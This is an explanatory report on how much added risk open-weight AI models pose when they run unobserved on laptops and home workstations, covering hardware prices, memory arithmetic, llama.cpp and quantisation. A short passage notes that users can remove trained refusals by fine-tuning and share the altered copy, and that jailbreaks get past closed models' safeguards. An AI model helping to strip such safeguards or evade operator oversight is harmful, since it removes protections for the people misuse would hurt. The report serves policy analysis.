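# Marginal risk of open-weight AI models that run on consumer hardware

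## Open weights, local use and the question of added risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Some open-weight models need a rack of specialised chips in a data centre, while others run on a laptop or a gaming computer. This difference matters for judging how much danger a release adds, because a model's hardware requirements determine who can use it and whether anyone else can tell.

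### Parameters, files and services

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers, called parameters or weights, determine what output the program computes from a given input. An "8B" model has 8 billion of them. Their values come from training, in which a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, which are fragments of about a word or less. The NTIA, which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, put the amount of training text at trillions of tokens in its 2024 report on open weights.

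Inference means running the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. The program reads the user's text, computes a likely next token, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts. Someone who downloads the weights gets the product of that kind of spending and pays only for disk space and inference.

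Most people never handle a model's weights file. They use a chatbot through a web page or an app, or they write software that sends requests through an API, a channel by which one program calls another. Their text goes to a data centre, where the company's computers run the inference and send back the answer. Such a company is a large operator, meaning one that runs models in data centres and can see, limit or stop what people do with them. It can keep logs and screen both the questions and the answers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the operator can also check who its users are, cap how fast they send requests, and block them at any time.

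Local inference involves no outside provider. The model's weights are stored and run on the user's own machine, which can stay disconnected from the internet. Renting a server from a cloud company falls in between. The user still picks the model and controls the software, but the cloud company has a record of the customer and can close the account. Writing on open weights often groups local and rented hardware together (the NTIA, for example, counts both as the user's own computing resources). That is fine for many purposes, but the two need to be separated when the question is who can see what the user is doing.

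An open-weight release also includes less than an open-source one. Bengio and colleagues arrange release options on a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to downloadable weights, and finally to releases that include the training code and data. Llama models come with licence restrictions and without training code, so they are open-weight but, by the usual standards, not open source. The distinction matters a great deal to scientists who want to reproduce a model. It hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are enough to run the model and licence terms will not deter someone who is planning a fraud.

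### What a developer gives up

Publishing weights is permanent, because people can copy the file and every copy works as well as the original. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual users with bad intentions. But people who already have the file can still use it and pass it on to others they know. Developers can also release weights without a hosting site. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a network in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. The NTIA remarked that BitTorrent exists so that no single party can control it.

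Mistakes in released weights are also permanent. A company that finds its hosted model giving out dangerous information can change the model or its filters for every user at once. A publisher of open weights can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the people who want the dangerous information have the most reason to keep the old one.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A hosting site may count downloads, but the count doesn't show whether someone used the model to write a school newsletter or ten thousand fraudulent emails. Solaiman and colleagues describe locally hosted models as harder to monitor than hosted ones, or impossible to monitor.

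Running open-weight models locally weakens safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and operators add filters, account checks and human reviewers. The operators' measures don't apply when people run the weights on their own computers. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but users can undo them with a modest amount of further training (fine-tuning) and then share the altered copy.

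People can bypass a closed model's safeguards with carefully worded prompts ("jailbreaks"), and the NTIA acknowledged that customers can sometimes do so by fine-tuning the model through the company's own API. But these attempts take place on the company's machines, so the company has a chance to notice later attempts even if it misses the earlier ones.

Many legitimate users choose open-weight models because no one else can monitor their use. A hospital can run a model over patient records without sending them to anyone. A researcher can count on having the same version next year, and speakers of a language that companies neglect can adapt a model to it. Any scheme that restored oversight of home use would take away some of these benefits, which is one reason the argument about open weights is hard to settle.

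### Three machines and what they cost

Individuals can use the weights they download only if they can run them. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability (the weights have been released) from access (a person has the means to use them). In their figures from early 2025, Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, even after quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. At roughly $25,000 each, eight chips cost about $200,000, not including a server. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger R1 ran on a personal computer.

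Consumer hardware means a phone, laptop, gaming computer or single workstation that a private person can buy and that has no data-centre chips. For running models, the main difference between these machines is their amount of fast memory, because a model runs well only if its parameters fit there.

The new 14-inch MacBook Pro starts at $2,899 with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple’s $2,899 MacBook PROLED hides a massive unified memory bottleneck* (2026). The article criticizes that amount as far too little for the price, but it is enough to run a small model. In the article's tests, two more expensive laptops ran an 8B Llama model at between 53 and 68 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra costs $5,899 with 128 gigabytes. Apple also sells a laptop with that much memory, but only with its most expensive laptop chip, according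 to Engadget's *Apple's new MacBook Pro tops out at $15K* (2026).

The gaming computer has an Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090, the top card in Nvidia's gaming range, with 32 gigabytes of its own very fast memory. The PC builder Maingear offered a complete machine with this card for $7,999 in a Cyber Monday sale in 2026. TechRadar's *The Nvidia RTX 5090 Founder's Edition costs $8,000* recommended the machine because the card alone cost a dollar more. Other versions of the card were cheaper, starting at $6,599.99 at the US retailer Newegg in mid-November, according to Infobae's *Una de las tarjetas gráficas más caras de Nvidia vuelve* (2026).

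The third machine is Apple's Mac Studio, a small desktop workstation. Its processor and graphics unit share one pool of memory, so a model can use most of it. According to Engadget's *Here's why Apple's Mac Studio has become so expensive*, Apple advertises the version with the M5 Ultra chip for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That version starts at $5,499 with 96 gigabytes of memory. With 512 gigabytes it costs at least $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026), or about a ninth of the price of the eight H100s. The eight-bit form of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes, so it should fit on the 512-gigabyte machine, but only for shorter texts, because the model's full text length needs another 123 gigabytes of working memory. These memory figures don't show how fast the machine would answer.

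These prices are a good deal higher than they were a year or two ago.

| Machine or part | Memory | Price in autumn 2026 | Earlier price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-inch MacBook Pro, M5 Max, 8 TB of storage | 128 GB | $10,149 | $7,349 (March 2026, same hardware) | Engadget |
| GeForce RTX 5090, card only | 32 GB | from $6,599.99 | $1,999 (official price) | Infobae |
| Mac Studio, top Ultra chip, 2 TB of storage | 256 GB | $11,299 | $7,499 (previous model at launch) | Engadget |
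| Mac Studio, top Ultra chip, 1 TB of storage | 512 GB | $22,299 | $9,499 (previous model, March 2025) | TechRadar |

The main cause is a shortage of memory chips, brought on by the boom in AI data centres. Manufacturers moved production to the memory used in AI accelerators, which takes about three times as much silicon wafer per bit as ordinary memory (Tom's Hardware, *Apple pulls $4,000 512GB Mac Studio upgrade option*, 2026). Apple dropped the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio in March 2026 and the 256-gigabyte one by May, and for a while buyers of the Ultra version could get at most 96 gigabytes. When the largest option came back in November, on the new model, each extra gigabyte cost 3.9 times what it had in 2025.

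This year has been even harder for graphics card buyers. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries, found at the start of November that prices had risen 35% in three months. Most versions of the RTX 5090 at Newegg cost over $9,300 in October, apparently in part because AI companies were buying the card for their own servers. Prices have since fallen somewhat. In Germany, the cheapest RTX 5090 cost about €7,176 on 30 November, down from almost €8,900 for the same model at some point in the previous two weeks, but Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) said it was unclear whether the fall would last. Market researchers at TrendForce, cited by Tom's Hardware in March, expected no real relief in the memory market before 2027 or 2028.

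The shortage has raised prices most for machines that can hold a large model. Some of these have gone up by half and others have more than doubled, while the cheapest 14-inch MacBook Pro went from $1,699 to $1,999, according to Engadget's *Here's how much the MacBook Pro cost in 2021 vs. 2026* (2026). The increases probably slow the spread of powerful home machines, but they don't reverse it. Anyone who bought a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio for $9,499 in 2025 still owns it and can load any new model a developer releases, provided it fits.

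### Who gains from a release

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. If four hardware shops in a town already sell crowbars, a fifth adds almost nothing to the risk of burglary, even though burglars use crowbars.

The added risk from releasing a model depends partly on where it can run. In 2024 the NTIA observed that large or heavily used models were more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, and noted that this affects whether legal tools such as takedown requests can work. If running a released model takes a data centre, the release mainly empowers organisations such as companies, universities and cloud providers, which are few enough that a regulator can find them and ask what they are doing. If a home computer is enough, the release empowers many more people, and a regulator can't easily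 see what they do.

It is far from obvious how much harm would follow. Nearly everyone who runs a model at home has no wish to hurt anybody, and Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. They worry about the highly motivated few. A model that fits on a laptop may also be too weak to give those few any information they couldn't have looked up. But a person working unobserved can try as often as they like, and can keep using a capable enough model for as long as they have the file. The added risk therefore depends largely on how capable a model machines like these three can run, and on what someone with bad intentions could already do without it.

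## What it takes to run a large model on one computer

How capable a model a home computer can run depends mostly on the computer's memory and memory bandwidth. The amount of memory determines which models fit. Bandwidth, the number of gigabytes the processor can read from memory each second, determines how fast they produce text. Computing power matters less as long as only one person is using the model. Anyone can estimate the limits on model size and speed with simple arithmetic before testing a machine.

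### Fitting a model into memory

The weights take up this much space:

> memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Many developers release their models at 16 bits per weight. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes, twice what an RTX 5090 holds. A typical quantised "4-bit" file averages about 4.5 bits per weight, because it also contains the scaling numbers that turn the short codes back into usable values. At 4.5 bits, the same model needs 18 gigabytes, which leaves 14 gigabytes free on the card.

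The model needs some of that free space for the text it is working on. For every token it reads or writes, each of its layers (the successive stages of its computation) produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when it refers back to that token later. The program stores these lists so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. This store is the KV cache, and in a standard design its size is:

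> KV cache, in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values that each layer keeps. Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers with 8 KV heads each and 128 numbers per head, a common layout at this size. Each token then adds 131,072 numbers, or about 0.26 megabytes at two bytes per number. A 10,000-token document takes 2.6 gigabytes, and the 14 free gigabytes fill up at around 53,000 tokens. The real limit is a bit lower because the program and the screen also use some of the card's memory.

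Developers often advertise models that can handle a million tokens, but that many may not fit on the user's machine, as Osman (2026) points out in *The Desktop Frontier*. Users can fit more tokens by storing the cache at 8 bits per number, which halves its size. Some newer models store much less per token, so the formula gives too high a figure for them.

On Apple's machines, macOS by default lets the graphics unit use only about three quarters of the shared memory, according to *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026), a guide by Pinggy, a company that sells remote access to home servers. On a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio, that is 384 gigabytes. The owner can raise the limit to about 472 gigabytes with a single command, but has to repeat it after each restart. GLM-5.2, a model with 743 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, takes up 418 gigabytes in its 4-bit form,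 so it exceeds the default limit but fits within the raised one.

### The speed limit for one user

Since the text appears one token at a time, the program has to run through the model's layers again for every new token. The storage inside the processor itself is far too small to hold billions of weights, so each time the processor has to read them from memory again. This puts a ceiling on the speed:

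> tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, so the computer must read all the weights each time. The RTX 5090 has a bandwidth of 1.79 terabytes a second, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition*. At 4.5 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model's weights take up 18 gigabytes, and dividing 1,790 by 18 gives a ceiling of about 100 tokens a second. Quantisation makes the model faster as well as smaller, since with 16-bit weights the ceiling would be 28 tokens a second, even if the card had room for them.

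Apple's machines have more memory than the gaming card, but their memory is slower. Apple (2026) lists memory speeds of 614 gigabytes a second for the best M5 Max, the chip in its top laptops, and 1.2 terabytes a second for the M5 Ultra in the Mac Studio. The same model could reach at most 34 tokens a second on the M5 Max and 67 on the M5 Ultra.

Long texts lower the speed ceiling because the processor also has to read the KV cache for every token. With 32,000 tokens in the example model's cache, the processor reads 26 gigabytes per token instead of 18, and the ceiling on the RTX 5090 falls from about 100 tokens per second to 68.

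Computing power limits how fast the program can read the user's prompt, a phase known as prefill, as Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*. The program has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can fetch a set of weights once and apply them to many tokens together. Apple's tests of two generations of its chips show the difference between reading and writing. The M5 had 28% more bandwidth than the M4, along with new circuits for the kind of arithmetic that models use. Pinggy reports that across six models the M5 produced the first token 3.3 to 4.06 times faster, but later tokens only 1.19 to 1.27 times faster. The gain in writing speed was just under the gain in bandwidth, as the formula would suggest.

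Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, calls it a happy accident that memory bandwidth is the main limit for a single user. Data centres use their enormous computing power by serving many people each time they read the weights. A person at home runs only one conversation, so a laptop's modest processor can usually process the weights as fast as the memory supplies them.

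### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model partly avoids the speed limit by using only some of its parameters for each token. Mistral Large 4, for example, whose weights Mistral AI released on 29 October 2026, has 128 blocks of parameters called experts. For each token, a small part of the model called the router picks four of them, and a fifth, shared expert always runs, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral (2026) reports that the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion, or about 5%, are active for each token.

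At 4.5 bits per weight, the whole model needs about 590 gigabytes, which is close to the 4-bit file's actual size of about 610 gigabytes (Lautier, *Mistral Large 4*). The processor reads only about 29 gigabytes for each token, so memory that delivers 800 gigabytes a second allows at most 27 tokens a second. A dense model of the same size would be limited to 1.4 tokens a second.

This reduces how much of the model the computer reads for each token, but not how much it must store, because the router may pick any of the experts for the next token. Langer (2026), in *Downloadable Doesn't Mean Deployable*, warns buyers against confusing the two. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 13 billion active parameters, but the computer must store all 284 billion, which take up about 150 gigabytes at 4 bits. A buyer who looked only at the active parameters might order a card with 16 gigabytes. The blogger msuiche writes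 in *Local Models Within Reach* that active parameters are the resource that matters, not total parameters, which is true for speed but not for memory.

No Mac can hold the 590 gigabytes of Mistral Large 4 in memory, so anyone running it on a single machine would have to leave part of it on the disk. If all the weights for a token came from a solid-state drive (SSD) that reads 7 gigabytes a second, reading them would take about four seconds. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take over twenty minutes.

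A model can still be slow when most of it fits in memory, because the rest has to be read from disk. Suppose a Mac Studio holds 472 of the model's 590 gigabytes in memory, and the router picks all experts about equally often. A fifth of the data read for each token, roughly 6 gigabytes, still comes from the disk. Reading that takes about 0.8 seconds, while reading the rest from memory takes a few hundredths of a second, so the machine would produce a little over one token a second. With one of the fastest SSDs on the market, which Pinggy puts at around 28 gigabytes a second, it could produce about four.

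### How llama.cpp works

The best-known program for running models at home is llama.cpp. The programmer Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 with the stated goal of running Meta's first LLaMA model on a MacBook at 4 bits per weight (Gerganov, 2023). It now supports a wide range of models and runs on Apple's chips, ordinary processors, and graphics cards from Nvidia, AMD and others.

llama.cpp is fairly easy to install. Research software for language models usually depends on many other packages, which have to be compatible with one another and with the graphics card's driver. llama.cpp is written in plain C and C++ and needs none of them. According to its instructions, recent versions can download a model from Hugging Face and start a conversation with one command. Another command starts a small server on the user's computer, with a chat page for the browser and an API that works like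 OpenAI's. Software written for a company's hosted model can therefore often use the local one with few changes.

The model comes as a file in a format called GGUF, which contains the weights along with the settings and vocabulary the program needs to use them. Very large models are split into several numbered files. Some developers publish GGUF files themselves, as Mistral does with *Magistral Small 1.2 (GGUF)*, a 24-billion-parameter model that fits on a single RTX 4090, Nvidia's previous top gaming card, or on a MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory. Companies such as Unsloth, which specialises in compressed models, also make GGUF files from other developers' weights, often within days of a release.

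llama.cpp normally opens a model file with memory mapping, which means the operating system reads each piece from disk when the program first needs it, instead of copying the whole file into memory at the start. If memory runs short, the system drops pieces that the program hasn't used recently, since it can read them from disk again. A model too large for the machine's memory will therefore still run, but very slowly. Pinggy notes that with memory mapping turned off, the same model would run out of memory and crash.

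A gaming computer has fast memory on its graphics card and slower, usually larger, ordinary memory that the main processor uses. llama.cpp can split a model's layers between the two, and the user chooses how many go on the card. Unsloth's example settings for a model with 671 billion parameters put just two layers on the card.

Generation slows sharply if even a small part of a model doesn't fit in the graphics card's memory. A dense 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 40 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per weight. Suppose an RTX 5090 holds 28 gigabytes of it and the other 12 sit in ordinary memory, which a typical desktop computer can read at perhaps 100 gigabytes a second. For each token, reading the card's share takes 0.016 seconds and reading the rest takes 0.12 seconds, so the computer can generate at most about 7 tokens a second. If the card could hold the whole model, the maximum would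 be 45.

Mixture-of-experts models can be split more efficiently between the graphics card and ordinary memory. The user can keep the parameters that every token needs, such as those that work with the KV cache, on the card and put the experts in ordinary memory. The model uses only a few experts at a time, so little data has to be read from the slower memory for each token. In hobbyists' measurements that Langer collected, software optimisations like this one raised the speed of DeepSeek V4 Flash from about 3 to nearly 26 tokens a second on one consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory. These are individual results, and a computer with slower ordinary memory would do worse. Splitting the model this way doesn't help on a Mac, where all the memory is equally fast.

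Another technique, speculative decoding, lets the large model produce more than one token each time the computer reads its weights. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The program keeps the predicted tokens up to the first one the large model rejects, and replaces that one with the large model's own choice. Checking several tokens takes only a little longer than producing one, because most of the time goes into reading the weights. If the program checks them correctly, the quality of the text doesn't suffer.

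Some models have an extra part that makes the guesses, a feature called multi-token prediction. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a version with this feature. In *model-bank*, a user named todie ran it on an RTX 5090 and got 99 tokens a second with multi-token prediction and 58 without. Speculative decoding can therefore exceed the formula's ceiling, which limits passes through the model rather than tokens. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, and it tends to be smaller in mixture-of-experts models because several tokens together need more experts than one does.

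People who don't want to deal with settings can use Ollama, which downloads and starts models with short commands, or LM Studio, which has a graphical interface. Apple's own software, MLX, can run, train and fine-tune models on a Mac. Pinggy finds MLX faster than llama.cpp on Apple's machines at the same number of bits, though llama.cpp has more heavily compressed versions to choose from.

Running a large model on one computer is still harder than opening a chatbot in a browser. Raffel remarks that even LM Studio users face a bewildering choice of models, and that they still have to work out which ones fit on their machine and how much compression to accept. Those decisions take some reading but no programming skill.

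### Measured speeds

The table compares the speeds people reported for local models with the ceilings from the formula. The ceilings assume 4.5 bits per weight and ignore the KV cache. The M3 Ultra, the chip in the previous Mac Studio, has a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes a second, according to iClarified (2026). The M4 Max, a laptop chip, has a bandwidth of 546 gigabytes a second. Its figures come from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face.

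| Model | Parameters (active) | Hardware | Ceiling, tokens/s | Reported, tokens/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B | 405B (all) | M3 Ultra | 3.6 | 2.9 | Pinggy |
| Dense 70B model | 70B (all) | M4 Max | 14 | 8–12 | *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* |
| Qwen 32B | 32B (all) | M3 Ultra | 45 | 31.2 | Pinggy |
| GLM-5.2 | 743B (40B) | M3 Ultra | 36 | 17.7 | Pinggy |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B (5.1B) | M4 Max | 190 | 40–60 | *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* |
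| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B (3B) | RTX 5090 | 1,060 | 58 | todie |

The formula works well for dense models, which mostly reach 60% to 85% of their ceiling. It greatly overestimates what mixture-of-experts models reach. GLM-5.2 reaches about half of its ceiling, gpt-oss-120b less than a third, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B around a twentieth.

This is probably because some of the work for each token takes about the same time no matter how few parameters are active. The program has to pick the experts, start many small calculations and choose the next token from the results. At 58 tokens a second, each token takes about 17 milliseconds, and reading the active weights takes less than one millisecond of that. The result also comes from one person's test, and a better-tuned setup might well be much faster.

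More careful tests show the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* compared an M4 Max with Nvidia's GB10, a chip for small desktop computers that has half the bandwidth. The extra bandwidth helped less when a model had fewer parameters to read per token. The M4 Max was 1.8 times as fast on Gemma 4 12B, a dense model, 1.5 times as fast on gpt-oss-120b, and 1.25 times as fast on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

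Estimates for new machines need some caution for the same reason. Pinggy's estimate of about 26 tokens a second for GLM-5.2 on the M5 Ultra, which assumes that speed rises in proportion to bandwidth, is probably somewhat high. Mistral Large 4 has a ceiling of 27 tokens a second, but it would probably run at about 13 if it reached about the same share of its ceiling as GLM-5.2 and a machine had enough memory to hold it.

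The same arithmetic can also be used to check advertised speeds. Unsloth's *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF* advertises more than 40 tokens a second on setups with 350 gigabytes of memory, using a trillion-parameter model by the Chinese company Moonshot compressed to 340 gigabytes. The model has about 32 billion active parameters, so at this level of compression it reads about 11 gigabytes per token. Reaching 40 tokens a second would take a bandwidth of at least 435 gigabytes a second. A high-end Mac Studio has that much bandwidth, but a desktop computer filled with ordinary memory would generate fewer than 10 tokens a second.

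Speeds also drop as a conversation gets longer. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports a loss of 30% to 50% past about 10,000 tokens on Apple's laptop chips. Reading the cache would not explain all of that loss in the 32-billion-parameter example, because 10,000 tokens add only about 15% to the data read. The extra calculations on a long text probably contribute too. In one set of tests that Pinggy cites, GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, produced between 10.7 and 16.7 tokens a second on the M3 Ultra, depending on the length of the text.

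People read at perhaps five tokens a second, so nearly all of these speeds are fast enough for conversation. One home machine can run a model with 743 billion parameters faster than people read.

### Where local running becomes impractical

Dense models become too slow to use at smaller sizes than mixture-of-experts models do. Llama 405B fits easily on a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio but generates only 2.9 tokens a second, and Pinggy considers dense models above about 120 billion parameters practically unusable on that machine. This matters less because the largest open-weight models of 2026, including Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 4, are all mixture-of-experts models.

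For large models, the limit is memory, and on a single machine that limit is currently somewhere below a trillion parameters at 4 bits. GLM-5.2 only just fits. Mistral Large 4 fits only in more heavily compressed versions of 233 to 378 gigabytes, and Lautier notes that nobody has published measurements of what the model loses in them. For the 4-bit version, Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips.

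Kimi K3, from Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes in its official form. Even the smallest compressed version needs about 610 gigabytes of memory. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* reports that someone ran Kimi K3 on one M3 Ultra Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory, at up to 3 tokens a second, presumably by reading part of the model from the disk. Pinggy's conclusion that no single Mac can run it is therefore a little too strict. Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* reports 36 tokens a second on four B200 GPUs.

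Owners can also connect several Macs by cable and spread a model across them. Four machines with 512 gigabytes each have 2 terabytes in total, enough for Kimi K3 in full. Apple says such a cluster runs models up to three times as fast as one machine. The four would cost about $89,000, at $22,299 each. Private individuals can legally buy them, but few will spend that much.

Experts differ on how large a model one computer can run, partly because they have different users in mind. Langer, who writes for companies, assigns models of 744 billion parameters and up to data centres. Osman says that GLM-5.2 runs on Nvidia's DGX Station, a large desk-side workstation, or on a server with eight professional graphics cards. A company needs hardware of that kind to serve many employees at once, but a single user can make do with a Mac Studio. The single user is the relevant case for the question of who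 can use a released model unobserved.

Long inputs are a harder problem to solve than model size. The M3 Ultra processes a prompt for GLM-5.2 at about 214 tokens a second, so 60,000 tokens of documents or program code take nearly five minutes before the answer starts. A 200-token reply then takes 11 seconds to generate. At about 78 tokens a second, the slowest prompt-processing speed in the tests of GLM-5, the same input would take 13 minutes.

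This affects agents most. An agent is a model set up to work through a task in many steps, such as running commands or searching files, and it takes in new text at each step. The program can avoid some of the waiting by keeping the KV cache for text it has already read, but new text always takes time. When Tom's Hardware tested gpt-oss-120b with a text of over 32,000 tokens, the GB10 wrote more slowly than the M4 Max but finished well before it, because it read the prompt much faster. The company EXO Labs combined a GB10 machine with a Mac Studio, which Willison reports gave a 2.8-fold speedup with a small model and a prompt of about 8,000 tokens.

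Running a model partly from disk is the slowest option that still works. Pinggy cites a test of a 212-gigabyte version of DeepSeek's R1 on a computer with 120 gigabytes of system and graphics memory combined. It produced 1.3 tokens a second with a text of 8,000 tokens and 1.0 with a text of 16,000, while the SSD read 2 to 5 gigabytes a second throughout. The formula gives about 1 token a second if all experts are used equally often and the disk reads 5 gigabytes a second. The slightly better result may come from the operating system keeping the most used experts in memory.

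At 1.3 tokens a second, a model is too slow for conversation, and even less practical as an agent that has to take hundreds of steps. A model that generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers takes over an hour to do so. But a computer left running for eight hours still writes about 37,000 tokens, enough for several long answers to questions entered the evening before.

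## How quantisation shrinks a model, and what is lost

Most large models that run on a home computer fit only because someone has rounded their parameters. Rounding also changes a model's output, so people at home usually run something slightly different from what the developer tested. If rounding did serious damage, the rounded version of a large model might be no more useful than a small model.

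### Rounding in blocks

A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, too few to describe the weights of a whole model directly. Quantisation programs therefore divide the weights into small blocks and store one multiplier, the scale, for each block. Each weight becomes a whole number from −8 to 7, and multiplying that number by the scale gives an approximate weight back. With a scale of 0.1, four weights come out like this:

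| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

One of llama.cpp's older formats, Q4_0, works this way with blocks of 32 weights, as Kurt (2026) explains in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* The scale itself takes 16 bits, so the cost per weight is:

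> (32 × 4 + 16) ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits

The blocks have to be small because the largest weight in a block determines the scale. If one of the 32 weights were 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0, and 0.12, 0.33 and 0.04 would all round to zero. In a small block, such an outlier makes only a few other weights less accurate. Even smaller blocks would be more accurate, but they need more scales and so more memory.

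Removing a bit slightly more than doubles the gap between neighbouring values, and the typical error grows with it. Going from 8 bits to 7 does much less harm than going from 3 to 2, because the errors at 8 bits are tiny.

### Better ways to round

llama.cpp's newer formats, the k-quants, group weights into super-blocks of 256 and split those into smaller groups with their own scales. To save space, they quantise the scales too. Some k-quants also use mixed precision, which means that they spend more bits on some parts of the model than on others. The "4-bit" in a format's name is therefore only approximate. Kurt lists the popular Q4_K_M format at about 4.5 bits per weight, but the size of his own file works out at 4.9.

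GPTQ, a method from 2022, rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the later ones to compensate for the rounding errors of earlier ones. Suppose two inputs to a layer usually rise and fall together, and their weights are 0.33 and 0.04. When both inputs are 1, the layer should add 0.37 to its output. Rounding each weight separately to one decimal place gives 0.3 and 0, which is 0.07 too little. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, adds the missing 0.03 to the second, and then rounds the second from 0.07 to 0.1. The total is 0.4, which is 0.03 too much, so the output is more accurate even though the second weight is further from its original value.

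The real method does this across whole layers and runs sample text through the model to find which inputs are correlated. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler, 2022) reduced the weights of models with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits each in about four hours of GPU time.

*AWQ* (2023) observes that some weights affect the output far more than others because they multiply large inputs. Protecting the most influential 1% can remove much of the error, according to *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025). AWQ enlarges the important weights before rounding and shrinks their inputs by the same factor, so the product stays the same. For example, it might multiply an important weight of 0.04 by four to get 0.16, which rounds to 0.2. Because the input is divided by four, the rounded weight has the same effect as a weight of 0.05. The error is 0.01 instead of 0.04, and the weight still takes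 up only four bits.

Both methods depend on the sample text. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to compress Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model by Alibaba, to 3 bits with different samples. The compressed model averaged 28% on their benchmarks when the sample was encyclopedia text, and 65% when it was worked mathematical solutions that the model had written itself. The 16-bit original averaged 73%. Two files with the same model name, method and number of bits can therefore differ greatly in quality, and someone choosing a download on Hugging Face may have no way to tell which is better.

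A developer can also round the weights during training, so that the model adjusts to the rounded values. One such method brought the 3-bit Qwen3-4B to 68% in Lian and colleagues' tests. This training takes more computing than GPTQ or AWQ, and most people who convert models at home don't attempt it.

### Models released at about 4 bits

Some developers now quantise their models before release. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights already in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, and it took that format into account in the last stage of training. MXFP4 stores weights in blocks of 32 that share an 8-bit scale, which comes to 4.25 bits per weight. Its 4-bit codes represent values that are closer together near zero, where most weights are. At 4.25 bits each, the 117 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b take up about 62 gigabytes, so the model fits easily on a laptop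 with 128 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI's published scores for gpt-oss already reflect any accuracy lost to MXFP4, its 4-bit format, because OpenAI tested the models in that format. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) applied MXFP4 to three small models after their training and found that it harmed their predictions more than the ordinary 4-bit formats did, so if gpt-oss loses little accuracy, the reason is probably how it was trained.

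Moonshot's Kimi K3 seems to be another case, since its official files work out at about 4.5 bits per weight. Releases like these are convenient for home users, but they leave less room for further shrinking. Going to 4 or 5 bits cuts a 16-bit model to less than a third of its size, whereas making Kimi K3 much smaller requires 3 bits or fewer, where the losses are larger.

### What 4 bits and 3 bits cost

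A model quantised to 4 bits answers short questions almost as well as the original. Kurt tested Llama-3.1-8B in 13 of llama.cpp's formats on five common benchmarks. The average score was 69.5 at 16 bits, 69.2 in Q4_K_M and 68.1 in Q3_K_M, a 3-bit format. Only the smallest 3-bit format scored clearly lower, at 65.5. One of the 5-bit formats scored higher than the original, surely by chance, so a difference of less than a point is not good evidence that one format is better than another.

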